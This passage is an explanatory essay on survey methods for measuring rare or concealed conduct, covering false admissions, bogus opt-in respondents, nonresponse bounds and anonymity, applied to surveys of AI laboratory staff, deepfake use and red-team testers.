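Concealment is the main worry for a habit that half of all users share, but when conduct is rare, false admissions also hide differences between groups. If one laboratory had a true rate of 1% and another had 5%, the survey would show 5.6% and 7.8%, so the second would look only slightly worse.

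False admissions remain a problem even when respondents are careful. In a laboratory of 1,000 staff where ten people falsified a test and six of them admit it, about ten more admissions will be false if 1% of the other 990 staff answer yes by mistake.

### Correcting for both errors

Rearranging the formula gives the true rate:

π = (observed rate − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

In the example, (5.55% − 5%) / (60% − 5%) gives the correct rate, 1%. The die question used in randomized response is a special case in which the researcher sets both rates. If everyone follows the rules, five in six people who did the thing say "yes", as do one in six who did not.

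With an ordinary question, nobody sets these rates, and small errors in the false-yes rate *f* make the corrected estimate badly wrong. If the researcher assumed that *f* was 4% instead of 5%, the corrected estimate would be 2.8%. If they assumed 6%, it would be −0.8%. Errors about candour matter much less here. Assuming 40% instead of 60% gives an estimate of 1.6%, and assuming 80% gives 0.7%.

Researchers can measure *s* by surveying people known to have engaged in the practice, as Preisendörfer and Wolter did with convicted people. Measuring *f* requires a group known not to have done so, and no laboratory can supply a list of engineers who have certainly never falsified a test. Using rates from another survey is risky, because both depend on the wording, the answer options and how the researchers found their respondents. The correction also increases random error. Dividing by 0.55 makes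 the standard error about 1.8 times as large, even if *s* and *f* are known exactly.

### Submarine licences and other impossible claims

Researchers can also roughly estimate the false-yes rate for direct questions by using items that almost nobody can truthfully claim, like the donated organ in the German crosswise survey. Pew Research Center's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* describes a February 2022 experiment in which 12% of opt-in respondents under 30 claimed to be licensed to operate a nuclear submarine, although the true share rounds to zero. The figure was 24% among respondents who said they were Hispanic and 2% among the others.

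Pew Research Center uses the term "bogus respondents" for people who try to complete surveys with as little effort as possible to earn rewards. It thinks some of them claim to be young or Hispanic to get past screening questions, so their answers are poor evidence about young or Hispanic Americans.

Bogus respondents can produce alarming headlines. In December 2023, an opt-in poll reported that 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. Pew Research Center asked an identically worded question of a panel recruited from random postal addresses, and 3% of those under 30 agreed. If 3% is correct and everyone who held the view said so, between 17% and 18% of the other young respondents in the opt-in poll must have agreed without meaning it.

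Pew Research Center also reports that bogus respondents have inflated the number of people who claim to have swallowed bleach to protect against COVID-19. These claims prompted *Did people really drink bleach to prevent COVID-19?* (Litman, Rosen and colleagues, 2023), a guide to protecting survey data from bogus answers.

The same behaviour could ruin an opt-in survey of AI developers' employees before anyone answered the question about shortcuts. Suppose one adult in 1,000 works for an AI developer and 5% of everyone else claims to. Of 100,000 people who see the screening question, 100 real employees and 4,995 impostors would pass it, so only about 2% of the sample would actually work for a developer.

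### Three ways to remove careless respondents

An obvious remedy is to find these people and delete their answers. In the Pew Research Center study *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, Mercer (2026) tested three ways to do this, using an opt-in survey of 11,114 American adults from November 2024.

The first method was to ask trap questions. Of all respondents, 6% said they used Fizzypress, a social media platform that Mercer's team had invented, and 9% said they had received payments in 2023 from a railway agency that closed in 1920. Another 8% said they had served on a type of icebreaker of which only two were built, and 10% said they had visited the International Space Station. Altogether, 18% of respondents gave a false answer to at least one trap question.

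The second method was Sentry, an automated check that screens people before a survey begins. It asks a few short questions and looks at technical details such as the respondent's device and location. CloudResearch, which sells Sentry, also supplied the sample. Sentry normally turns away anyone who fails, but for the test it let everyone through and recorded the results. Almost half failed, most often because they gave a poor answer to an open-ended question.

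The third method, which political pollsters often use, was to ask respondents for their name and address and look them up in a commercial database of registered voters. About half gave their details, and the researchers found 73% of those people in the database, so this method kept only 36% of the sample.

Nobody knew which respondents were really bogus, so Mercer compared signs of careless answering before and after each screen:

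| | No screening | Trap questions | Sentry | Voter database |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents kept | 11,114 | 9,151 | 5,745 | 3,977 |
| Said "yes" to at least 10 of 15 questions | 7% | 1% | 2% | 12% |
| Gave a nonsensical or otherwise unsuitable written answer | 12% | 7% | 5% | about 12% |
| Average advantage of being listed first | 7 points | 3 points | 4 points | 9 points |
| Kamala Harris's lead over Donald Trump | 0 points | 3 points | 6 points | 7 points |

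The fourth row relies on 13 questions for which the survey varied the order of the answer options. Attentive people should give much the same answers whatever the order, but careless people tend to pick an option near the top.

Trap questions and Sentry both helped. Some of the fall in "yes" answers was inevitable, because the traps remove people who say "yes" too readily. The reduction in the effect of answer order is better evidence, because the traps did not screen people for it. But neither method removed that effect completely, and Sentry discarded more than three thousand people whom the traps would have kept.

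Matching respondents against the voter database made two of the signs worse. People who refused to give their details were mostly genuine. Only 3% of them said "yes" to ten or more questions, compared with 12% of those who agreed. Some bogus respondents supplied details that matched a real voter, though perhaps not their own. In surveys of AI misuse, the people most worried about their privacy may have the most to report, so asking for identification could drive them away while bogus respondents remain.

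The election result shows that false answers are not always random. Trump won by about 2 points, so the unscreened tie was closer to the outcome than any of the screened results. Mercer found that genuine respondents in the sample leaned towards Harris, while careless ones leaned heavily towards Trump, and the two errors partly cancelled out. Respondents who said "yes" to ten or more questions favoured Trump by 30 points. In an earlier study that asked about the 2020 election, people who answered this way favoured Joe Biden by at least 34 points, so many of them may just name the winner. A correction that assumes careless answers are random would not account for this pattern.

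As in the German survey, the correction depends heavily on which impossible item researchers use. Suppose 10% of an unscreened sample like this one admitted to some rare misuse of AI, and 60% of real offenders answered truthfully. The corrected estimate is 7.4% if the false-yes rate is the 6% from the invented platform, but zero if it is the 10% from the space station.

Researchers can get a better estimate of the false-yes rate by leaving one trap question out of the screening and using it to measure the careless answers that the screening missed. If 2% of the respondents who passed every other check still claimed to have visited the space station, researchers would have some basis for assuming a false-yes rate of about 2% for a similar question. The trap should have the same format as the sensitive question and appear near it, because attention can fade during a survey.

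Mercer considers surveys that recruit offline by random sampling generally immune to bogus respondents, because people can't volunteer for them repeatedly to collect rewards. In an earlier Pew comparison, 8% of opt-in respondents said "yes" to at least ten of 16 questions, compared with 1% to 2% on randomly recruited panels. A survey sent to a laboratory's staff list should have the same advantage. But its respondents could still misread a question, and a false-yes rate of 1% matters when the true rate is also about 1%.

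### Sexual AI images: 55% of teenagers or 8%?

Two surveys of American teenagers in 2025 differ so much that at least one of them must be badly wrong. *Prevalence of generative artificial intelligence sexualized image usage by adolescents* (Steel, 2026) reports that 55.3% had used a "nudification" tool, which makes a clothed person in a picture appear naked, to create at least one image. Common Sense Media found that 8% had created sexual content with AI.

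| | Steel | Common Sense Media |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | 11–24 January 2025 | 21 November–9 December 2025 |
| Respondents aged 13–17 | 557 | 1,314 |
| Recruitment | Qualtrics panel, through parents | Several opt-in panels, through parents |
| Conduct | Using a nudification tool on a picture of oneself | Creating any AI-generated nudes or sexual content |
| Answers that count as an admission | Four out of five | Two out of five |
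| Result | 55.3% | 8% |

Steel's abstract gives 55.3% as the share of teenagers who had created an image, but the results section gives it as the share who had made images of themselves. It is not the share who made images of classmates without permission. Common Sense Media's question covered pictures of anybody, including the respondent, and counted people in revealing clothes as sexual content. It was also asked ten months later, when the tools had had more time to spread. Both differences should have made its figure higher than Steel's, but it was lower.

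Chance cannot explain the gap either. If Steel's respondents had been a simple random sample, the 95% interval would run from about 51% to 59%. The survey did not use a probability sample, although the paper calls it nationally representative. Qualtrics, a survey company, filled demographic quotas from a panel of families, so the sample matched the country on characteristics such as race and region.

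Common Sense Media's sample was also opt-in, although Burson, which ran the survey, set minimum numbers of respondents for some groups and weighted the results to census figures. Opt-in recruitment may have distorted both results, but it cannot by itself explain why they differ.

#### Who took part

In the first step of Steel's recruitment, 967 of the 9,098 parents who saw the consent form agreed, or about 11%. Parents could read the whole questionnaire before deciding, and Steel acknowledges that the children of those who agreed may differ from the rest.

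Selective consent would have to be extreme to account for the result, though. Suppose 8% of the children of all 9,098 parents, or about 728 children, had made such images. For makers to be 55.3% of the 967 children allowed to take part, about 73% of makers' parents would have had to consent, compared with 5% of other parents. Few parents are likely to know about the images, and those who do might be more reluctant to let a child answer questions about them.

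Of the 936 teenagers who agreed to continue, 264 (28%) then gave an age outside the 13–17 range, even though the panel was supposed to contain teenagers of the right age. Steel excluded them, along with 115 who did not finish or failed a check, which left 557. Perhaps some parents opened their child's link and answered the survey themselves. Anyone who did so but gave an eligible age would not have been removed by the age question.

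In Common Sense Media's survey, parents read the consent form and then handed their own phone or computer to their teenager. This made it more likely that the person answering was a teenager, but a teenager might hesitate to admit anything on a parent's device. Of the 6,666 people who opened the survey, 4,232 did not qualify, 356 dropped out and 213 arrived after their quota was full. Attention checks removed another 136. That leaves 1,729 people, 415 more than the final sample, so the researchers may have deleted others afterwards.

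#### What careless answers could explain

The answer options could have produced part of the gap. Steel's respondents chose from "never" and four frequencies, ranging from once or twice to regularly, so someone answering at random would have an 80% chance of reporting the conduct. Common Sense Media asked whether respondents or someone they knew had created such content. Only two of its five options included an admission about oneself, so a random answer would be an admission 40% of the time.

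Careless answers cannot explain the whole gap between the two surveys. Even if every respondent in both had answered at random, the results would have been 80% and 40%, a gap of 40 points, but the actual gap is 47. If the true rate was 8% and only Steel's survey had careless respondents, about two thirds of its respondents would have had to choose at random. Steel also reports that most use appeared to be occasional, whereas random choices would be spread evenly over the four frequencies.

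Both surveys tried to remove careless respondents. Steel used one attention check, while Qualtrics blocked duplicate entries and excluded people who answered very quickly or in an obvious pattern. Mercer notes that checks for speed and repeated answers miss most bogus respondents. Common Sense Media used "red herring" questions, speed checks and fraud-detection software. Neither account of the methods gives the share of teenagers who claimed something impossible, the figure that would help most in estimating false admissions.

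Some teenagers may also have misunderstood what Steel meant. The questionnaire described tools that show what people might look like without clothing, and a respondent skimming it might have thought of apps for trying on clothes. No published evidence shows how often this happened.

#### Which figure is more believable

Concealment would have to be severe for Steel's figure to be right. If 55.3% of teenagers had made such images, and nobody in Common Sense Media's survey falsely claimed to have done so, only about one in seven of those who had made them would have admitted it. By comparison, almost two in three of the convicted people in Preisendörfer and Wolter's study admitted their convictions.

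Other surveys also make 55.3% hard to believe. According to Steel, 44% of respondents had shared a nudified picture of themselves. A 2025 survey of 3,466 American teenagers, reported by PsyPost, found that about 24% had sent a naked or semi-naked image. It would be odd if sharing artificial nude pictures were almost twice as common as sharing nude pictures of any kind.

Thorn's *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025) surveyed 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20, about three months before Steel's survey. Only 31% of those aged 13 to 17 had heard the term "deepfake nudes", though people can use a tool to make them without knowing the term. Across the whole sample, 2% said they had made such images of another person. This is a narrower act than the other two surveys measured, so the figure should be lower than theirs.

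Steel found no significant difference in admissions between teenagers who answered alone and the 20% who had a parent beside them. Teenagers who had really engaged in the conduct would presumably be less willing to admit it with a parent watching, so the lack of a difference might suggest careless answers. This evidence is weak because only about 110 teenagers had a parent present, so a difference of 10 percentage points would probably not have been statistically significant.

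Steel's estimate is therefore probably much too high, but the published data are not enough to separate the reasons. Common Sense Media's 8% may also be wrong. If 60% of makers were candid and nobody made a false admission, it would imply a true rate of 13%. At the same level of candor, the corrected rate would be about 5% with a false-yes rate of 5%, and zero with a false-yes rate of 8%. A true rate well below 8% would be easier to reconcile with the 13% of teenagers who said they knew a maker.

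Thorn's 2% represents just 24 people, and Thorn describes what they said about their motives as only a first indication. If 2% of respondents falsely answered yes, that would be enough to produce all 24. When conduct is rare, detailed findings about the people who admit to it can mostly describe people who never did it.

### Adults who admit making or sharing sexual deepfakes

Surveys of adults give lower and more consistent figures. *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery* (Umbach, Henry and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 16,693 people in ten countries in May and June 2023 through the polling company YouGov. In that survey, 1.8% admitted creating, sharing or threatening to share deepfake pornography of someone (95% interval 1.4% to 2.2%). About 1.0% reported creating it, 1.0% threatening to share it and 0.7% sharing it, and some people reported more than one of these acts.

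The questions came in stages. People who reported an experience with digitally altered images then said whether the material was a video and, if so, whether it was a deepfake. A careless respondent who said "yes" half the time would do so at all three stages only one time in eight, so the design should reduce false admissions. It also excludes real cases, including deepfake photographs and videos that the respondent wasn't sure about. The survey also announced its subject at the start, which may have deterred some offenders.

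A later survey by Umbach's team produced a figure of 3.2%. Hedrih (2026), in *Perpetrators of AI sexual abuse often view their actions as a joke*, reports that the survey covered 7,231 adults in Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States, whom the market research company Sago recruited from its online panels. *Engagement in Deepfake Pornography* (2026) gives the same sample size.

The rise from 1.8% to 3.2% is not evidence of a trend. The later survey counted photographs as well as videos, and it asked people how many times they had done each thing instead of leading them through stages. The researchers also chose its three countries for their high traffic to deepfake pornography. In the 2023 survey, Australia (2.4%) and the United States (2.6%) had the highest rates of the ten countries, so a survey of similar countries would have given a higher figure even if nothing had changed.

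Both figures are low enough that false admissions could account for much of them. If 60% of offenders answered truthfully, the earlier 1.8% would imply a true rate of 3.0% with no false admissions, but only 0.5% if 1.5% of non-offenders falsely said yes.

The estimate for viewing such images is more robust to false admissions. In the later survey, 18% said they had deliberately looked at sexual deepfakes. If 3% of people who had not done so said "yes", and everyone who had done so answered honestly, the true rate would be 15.5%. At the same false-yes rate, the true rate of making, sharing or threatening to share images would be 0.2%, rather than the reported 3.2%.

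Some patterns among people who admitted these acts also resemble the effects of careless answers. In the 2023 survey, men were more likely than women to report making deepfake pornography, but they were also more likely to say that someone had made it of them (1.6% of men against 0.7% of women). This is surprising because most such videos online show women. Umbach and colleagues suggest that sexual blackmail, which often targets men and may leave nothing online, could explain it. Or men in online samples may carelessly answer "yes" more often than women do. In Mercer's survey, the share of men who failed the trap questions was 9 percentage points higher than the share of women.

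Hedrih reports that younger people, non-white people and people with a disability were more likely to admit making, sharing or threatening to share sexual deepfakes. These differences may be real, but bogus respondents often claim to be young or Hispanic, and someone who says "yes" to everything would also say "yes" to having a disability. Before concluding that any of these groups is more likely to misuse deepfakes, researchers would need to check whether its members were also more likely to claim that they had been to the space station, which would suggest false or careless answers.

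## Surveys of AI developers and laboratory staff

A survey of AI laboratory staff has to keep impostors out without scaring real employees away. A 2026 survey by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that campaigns for stronger protections for AI workers, shows how hard it is to do both.

The survey is open to any employee of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic or Meta. A core part takes about five minutes and an extended part another ten. The questions cover what concerns staff could raise, what stops them from speaking up, how their company evaluates concerns and which channels they can use. AIWI developed the survey with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved its structure and questions.

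Most of the survey's design is meant to reassure people who fear exposure. Every question is optional, including the one about the respondent's employer. AIWI says it does not use cookies or record IP addresses. It tells anyone on a work computer to switch to a personal device and a private network. AIWI stores any contact details respondents leave separately from their answers.

AIWI plans to publish a report but says it will not compare or rank companies, so staff can't help or hurt their employer by distorting their answers. But someone who wants a stronger whistleblower law, for example, might still exaggerate the barriers to speaking up. People who have already thought about whistleblowing are also more likely to have heard of AIWI and to trust it. Ethics approval covers how researchers treat participants and doesn't make the sample representative.

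The results also will not show how common safety shortcuts are, because the survey is about concerns, and many people may have the same concern.

### Proving employment without giving a name

Without names, cookies or IP addresses, AIWI cannot easily tell whether a response came from an employee, or whether one person answered five times. It relies on four checks instead:

- it recruits through particular routes, which give some indication of who is answering;
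- it includes "trivial" questions about details that only insiders should know;
- it looks for odd patterns in how people move through the survey;
- it removes responses that contradict themselves.

The check on how people move through the survey is hard to reconcile with AIWI's promises. The survey page advertises "no metadata collection", but the FAQ on the same page says that AIWI monitors metadata on survey completion. This may be harmless data, such as how long each page took. But a cautious engineer who notices the contradiction may close the survey, and a list of exactly what AIWI records would be more reassuring.

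Recruitment routes can reveal a respondent's employer, just as coupon numbers reveal who recruited whom. If AIWI sent a separate link to a group of Anthropic staff, anyone who used it would probably work there, even if they skipped the question about their employer. Distributing the link more selectively would give better evidence of where respondents work but weaken their anonymity.

Insider questions involve the same trade-off, because a correct answer about one company's internal structure identifies the company. But they can be very effective against guesswork. Suppose 200 employees and 200 outsiders answer three insider questions with four options each. An outsider who guesses has a 1 in 64 chance of getting all three right. If employees get each question right 95% of the time, about 171 employees and three outsiders will pass.

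Former employees and contractors might also know the answers to the insider questions, while new staff might not. Anyone who passed could share the answers online. Every question is optional, so some genuine employees will skip the insider questions for fear of identifying themselves. Discarding their responses would remove the most cautious people from the sample, but keeping them would let in any impostor who skipped the same questions.

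Some of the privacy advice is also weaker than it looks. AIWI suggests that people who want to book an interview use an email alias, and that Google users create one by adding "+survey" to their username, which leaves the original username visible. The option it recommends for iCloud users gives much better protection because it generates a random address.

A safer arrangement would divide the work between two organisations. One would check that each person works for a developer and let them draw a code at random from a sealed pile. The other would run the survey and accept each code once, without learning who had drawn it. This would stop most impostors and repeat answers. The first organisation would still know who had taken part, though not what they had said, and a participant could give their code to somebody else.

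### What the missing answers could hide

Even if every respondent is genuine, nonresponse can make a survey's result almost meaningless. In a hypothetical survey, researchers invite 4,000 laboratory staff and 200 answer. Of these, 120 (60%) say they have stayed silent about a safety concern. The usual 95% interval, about 53% to 67%, assumes that the 200 are a random sample, but they chose to answer.

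Worst-case bounds make no assumption about the other 3,800. If none of them stayed silent, the true share is 120 out of 4,000, or 3%. If all of them did, it is 3,920 out of 4,000, or 98%. With a response rate of *r* and a share *y* of respondents who say "yes", the bounds are:

lowest possible share = *ry*

highest possible share = *ry* + (1 − *r*)

The gap between the upper and lower bounds is 1 − *r*, the share of invited people who did not answer. Inviting ten times as many people would not narrow it if 95% of them still ignored the survey. The bounds also assume that every answer is true, so false denials or false admissions could put the real figure outside them.

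Employers' own surveys get higher response rates, but the bounds on the true share often remain far apart. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) describes a company's anonymous survey of its employees about the AI tools they used. The 412 respondents were 15.8% of the staff, so the bounds for any yes-or-no question would be about 84 points apart. *AI-Mediated Employee Voice and Performance* (2026), a planned study of weekly staff surveys at a large consulting firm, reports a 60% response rate for 2025, which leaves the bounds 40 points apart. If 60% of the consultants who responded said they had kept quiet about a problem, the true share could be anywhere from 36% to 76%.

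Researchers can sometimes check a survey by comparing respondents with the rest of the company. The invitation to the survey about AI tools specifically asked colleagues who were sceptical of AI to take part. Among respondents, 3% used no tool that the company paid for, which matched the rest of the staff. This match is good evidence that the survey did not miss people who avoid AI. No company has a similar figure for how many employees have kept a safety concern to themselves, so a survey on that subject cannot be checked this way.

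The worst-case bounds are extreme because they allow everyone who didn't answer to be alike. A less extreme approach is to ask how the result changes if people who stayed silent were more or less likely to respond than other staff. In the invented survey, each of these combinations would produce the same 200 answers and the same 60%:

| Response rate of people who stayed silent | Response rate of other staff | True share who stayed silent |
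|---|---|---|
| 3.7% | 11% | 82% |
| 4% | 8% | 75% |
| 5% | 5% | 60% |
| 7% | 3.5% | 43% |
| 9% | 3% | 33% |

If *k* is the response rate in the first column divided by the one in the second, then:

true share = *y* / [*y* + *k*(1 − *y*)]

The direction of the difference is hard to predict, because someone who was too afraid to speak in a meeting may also be too afraid to answer a survey, or may welcome the first safe chance to speak.

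Following up a small random sample of the people who did not answer would help more than a larger survey. Suppose researchers pick 100 of the 3,800 nonrespondents at random and work hard to reach them. If 80 respond and 24 of those say they stayed silent, the estimated share among all nonrespondents is between 24% and 44%, depending on how many of the 20 who still refuse also stayed silent. The bounds for all 4,000 staff narrow from 3%–98% to about 26%–45%, although sampling error would widen the new range by 8 or 9 points at each end.

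Following up with nonrespondents is difficult in an anonymous survey because researchers don't know who has already answered. Participants could use a separate form, not linked to their answers, to confirm that they took part. A survey with an open link may not have a list of people to follow up with. The response rate would then have to be calculated from the total number of eligible employees, including those who never heard about the survey.

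### When a team is too small to hide in

Respondents can be identified without their names if their other details describe only one person. Suppose a survey of 200 people records each person's company (one of six), type of job (one of five) and length of service (one of four bands). That makes 120 combinations, with fewer than two respondents for each on average. A manager who saw that a safety researcher with less than a year at the company had reported a falsified test might know who it was.

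Surveys often protect respondents by not publishing results for small groups. Blind, an anonymous app for professionals, surveyed 1,552 workers in India in July 2026 about job security. According to Mint's *More than half of India's AI workers expect layoffs soon*, Blind left companies with fewer than ten responses out of its company-level analysis. In a survey of laboratory staff, the same rule might hide the results of a small safety team, which could be the group researchers most want to know about.

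A minimum group size does not always protect respondents' anonymity, because readers can subtract one result from another. Suppose one table in a report shows that five of the 12 people on a team stayed silent about a concern, and another shows that four of the team's 11 permanent employees did. Both groups have more than ten members, but readers can work out that the team's only contractor stayed silent.

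Written comments can also identify people, through their phrasing or the mention of a project. A manual check of the consulting firm's surveys found that about 19% contained at least one comment. If a similar share of AI staff wrote comments, researchers could publish a summary of the themes and withhold the original wording.

A study can also hide participants' identities from readers without hiding them from the employer. *Uneven Self-Reported AI Use* (2026) studied eleven teams in a software organisation and omits the names of the organisation, its products and individuals. But the organisation commissioned the research, and one of its staff conducted every interview by live video. The questions covered sensitive data and awareness of company policy, so any employee who reported breaking the policy would have been admitting it to a colleague.

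### Surveys of industry practice

Academic researchers have studied how companies carry out "responsible AI" work, a broad term that includes fairness, privacy and safety. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people in the industry. Of these, 106 used interviews, with an average of 27 participants, and 26 used workshops, with an average of 12. Only 28 used surveys. Interviews can explain why people skip a step, but a sample of 27 is too small to estimate how many people skip it.

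The surveys had a mean of 201 participants, but a few large ones raised the average. If three of the 28 had 1,000 participants each, the other 25 would have averaged about 105. About 80% of the 161 studies included participants from the United States, but only nine included anyone from Asia, so they provide little evidence about developers in China.

Researchers often recruit whoever they can find. For *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), a study of how people think about AI, the first author searched for online LinkedIn events about AI in July 2021 because they had public attendee lists. The study eventually included interviews with 57 practitioners. Such lists are a convenient sampling frame, but they omit staff who avoid public events, perhaps because their work is confidential.

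Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026), in *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, asked about specific safety steps. They surveyed 303 people in jobs related to product management, recruited through Prolific, and interviewed another 25 product managers. Survey respondents ticked the practices they had adopted:

| Practice | Share who reported it |
|---|---|
| Protecting data privacy | 46.9% |
| Training in responsible AI | 42.6% |
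| Testing for fairness or bias | 30.0% |
| Auditing generative AI tools | 25.4% |
| Adversarial testing or red-teaming | 14.2% |
| None | 19.8% |

The other 85.8% did not necessarily skip adversarial testing. Some may have had no product to test, because people could take part if they only used a chatbot in their everyday work. About half of participants described themselves as product managers, and almost a quarter worked in product marketing. Only a fifth worked in information technology, while others worked in industries such as manufacturing and retail.

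To calculate how often people skip a test, researchers need to know how many were supposed to run it. About 43 respondents reported adversarial testing. If they were among 60 people who should have done it, the skip rate is 28%, but if they were among 200, it is 79%. Researchers could improve the survey by first asking respondents whether their last product required an adversarial test, and then asking those who said "yes" whether anyone had run it.

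Social desirability bias probably raises the figures in this survey because the questions are about good practices, and people who want to look responsible will claim to have run tests they skipped. The same bias would lower the figures in a survey about shortcuts, because these people would deny skipping tests.

Smith and colleagues also found that adversarial testing was much more common among respondents who said their organisation had a policy on generative AI. They describe it as up to fourteen times more likely, but their figure of 14.44 is a ratio of odds, and odds are the chance of doing something divided by the chance of not doing it. If 2% of people without a policy ran such tests, an odds ratio of 14.44 would imply that about 23% of people with one did, which is roughly 11 times the share. If 10% of people without a policy ran them, about 62% of people with one would, or six times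 the share. Policies may encourage testing, but the association could also come from careless respondents who tick every box and so report both.

Some product managers in the interviews assumed that other teams had already checked whether the company was using AI responsibly. If every team assumes this, nobody runs the test, and they could all truthfully deny having taken a shortcut because nobody remembers deciding to skip it. A question about shortcuts would therefore miss the omission. Asking whether a particular test took place, and who ran it, would be more likely to uncover it.

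### The claim that 82% have stayed silent

*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, October 2026) reports a survey by the marketing agency Movchan in which 82% of "AI workers" said they had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because speaking up felt professionally risky. More than half (54%) said this had happened more than once. Asked why, 42% cited fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40% cited fear of losing shares in the company.

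The headline describes silence about safety, but the question covered any concern about safety, capability or accuracy. An employee who kept quiet when a manager exaggerated how well a product worked would count, and one who said nothing about a wrong number in a presentation might too. The share who had stayed silent about a danger could therefore be much lower than 82%, even if everyone answered honestly.

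Without a known sample size and recruitment method, the 82% describes only the people who answered. Chance alone would give a 95% interval of about 71% to 93% with 50 randomly chosen respondents, and about 79% to 85% with 500. Recruitment matters more, because if people who had stayed silent were three times as likely to answer as other staff, the true share would be 60%, and if ten times as likely, 31%.

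Readers would also need to know who counts as an AI worker. The term could cover only researchers at frontier laboratories or extend to anyone who helps to install an office chatbot. On a paid panel, people might falsely claim to work in AI to qualify for the reward, just as some respondents claim to be licensed to operate a submarine.

In the same survey, 72% said they would support a pause in developing AI capabilities. This is not enough to show that the survey attracted people who were already worried about AI, because such views had also become more respectable. A month earlier, according to The Irish Times' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had spoken in favour of slowing down.

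The claim is plausible evidence that some employees keep quiet because they fear the consequences, but it is not a reliable estimate of how many staff at AI laboratories do so.

### Contracts, shares and whistleblower law

Employment terms affect who answers a survey and what they can say. A confidentiality agreement restricts what employees may reveal, whether it makes the company look good or bad, while a non-disparagement agreement restricts only criticism. If former employees who signed a non-disparagement agreement avoid surveys when they have criticisms, the responses will make the company look better than it is.

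Employees who are paid partly in shares can lose a lot of money by speaking out. Many technology companies hand over these shares across several years, and employees who lose their jobs usually lose whatever they have not yet received. News Anyway's *Meet the AI Whistleblowers Risking Everything to Expose Big Tech's Blind Spots* (2026) describes how Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement that would have permanently limited what he could say about the company. He was apparently prepared to give up a large shareholding.

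Suppose a laboratory has 4,000 staff, of whom 1,000 have large unvested holdings. Half of these 1,000 know of a safety shortcut, as do 10% of the other 3,000, so the true share is 20%. If 2% of the first group and 6% of the second answer a survey, 10 of the 20 respondents from the first group and 18 of the 180 from the second will report a shortcut. The survey estimate would then be 14%.

Researchers could correct this by weighting each group by its actual share of the workforce, which gives 0.25 × 50% + 0.75 × 10% = 20%. The correction works only if, within each group, people who know of a shortcut are as willing to answer as those who don't. It also requires respondents to reveal roughly how many company shares they are waiting for, which makes them easier to identify.

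Legal protection for whistleblowers depends on what they disclose and to whom. California's SB 53 protects certain safety staff who report serious dangers to the authorities or to managers with the power to act. Answering an outside researcher's survey is neither kind of report. A federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act was still a proposal in May 2026, according to News Anyway. Stronger laws might encourage employees to go to a regulator without making them more willing to answer a survey.

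Restrictions on what staff can say can also change over time or differ between companies. Wilkins (2026), in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*, reports growing frustration among Google DeepMind employees in London at legally binding limits on their speech. If one laboratory had stricter rules than another, its staff might report fewer problems even if it had more of them. Similarly, a rise in reported concerns after a laboratory relaxed its rules could reflect more problems, greater freedom to report them, or both.

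The same difficulty affects counts of people who seek help. News Anyway reports that the number of people contacting AIWI has tripled since early 2025. This may be because more employees had something to report, or because more had heard of AIWI or come to trust it.

### Open letters and testimonies

The number of signatures on an open letter gives only a lower bound on how many people agree with it. If 100 of a laboratory's 4,000 staff sign a letter calling for stronger safeguards, presumably at least 2.5% of the staff support it. The other 97.5% may disagree, may be afraid to sign or may never have seen the letter, so support could be as high as 100%. In June 2024, current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed the "Right to Warn" letter about speaking out on AI risks. The letter showed that some insiders were worried enough to sign a public statement, but not how many others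 agreed.

Private interviews can reach people who would not sign a public statement. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) describes a report that the company Gladstone AI wrote for the US State Department. Gladstone spoke with more than 200 experts, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic. One person accused an unnamed laboratory of a lax approach to safety. Another, described as having direct knowledge of a laboratory's practices, judged that the laboratory was gaming its safety evaluations. The experts were not a random sample of laboratory staff, so counting those who raised concerns would not show how common such concerns were.

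News reports have the same limitation. When the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned publicly in September 2026, a colleague wrote in a group chat, "It's what we've all been saying." The chat's members may well have agreed, but people tend to join chats with colleagues who share their views. The Irish Times based its account on a dozen employees at several companies, six of whom said that some staff were urging executives to pause development. Mint's *Anthropic, OpenAI employees raise AI safety concerns* summarises an Axios report that drew on more than two dozen sources. Some people may have spoken to both The Irish Times and Axios, so adding the two groups could count them twice.

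Statements about how often something happens are not always based on counts. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, reports a warning from the researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning that "internal safeguards have not been deployed" on many occasions when laboratories use AI models themselves. Calculating a rate would require a list of each time laboratories used AI models internally and a record of which safeguards were running.

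Testimony can nevertheless establish that something happened, which a survey often cannot do. One well-documented case of a laboratory gaming an evaluation would prove that the practice exists, whereas if 1% of staff reported it in a survey, those reports might all be careless answers. Testimony can also suggest more precise survey questions. According to News Anyway, whistleblowers have described companies disregarding red-team results that conflicted with launch schedules. A survey could ask staff whether, in the past 12 months, a manager had released a model without fixing a red-team finding that the company's own rules required fixing before release.

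## Red-teamers and outside testers

AI testers work under very different arrangements. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) describes a mix of employees, invited experts, crowdworkers, specialist firms and volunteers. OpenAI asked more than 50 experts to help test GPT-4 before its release in March 2023. Anthropic once enlisted several hundred untrained crowdworkers, and more than 2,000 volunteers tested large models at a hacking conference in 2023.

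A survey of concealment could divide testers into five groups. The last column of the table lists possibilities rather than findings.

| Group | Who holds a list | What members might conceal |
|---|---|---|
| In-house staff | The developer | Failures they leave out of reports |
| Contractors | Staffing agencies, crowdwork companies and specialist firms, each with its own part | Tests they cut short to please a client |
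| Academic testers | Nobody, though papers and datasets name many of them | Findings they never publish or report |
| Bounty hunters, who report flaws for rewards | Bounty platforms and developers | Flaws that earn no reward, or that they keep for a better offer |
| Hobbyists | Nobody, though forums show account names | Techniques they share privately or sell |

Adding the lists together would count some people more than once, because one person can belong to several groups. A doctoral student, for example, might publish papers about AI flaws, collect bounties and swap tips on a forum.

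### How researchers have reached testers

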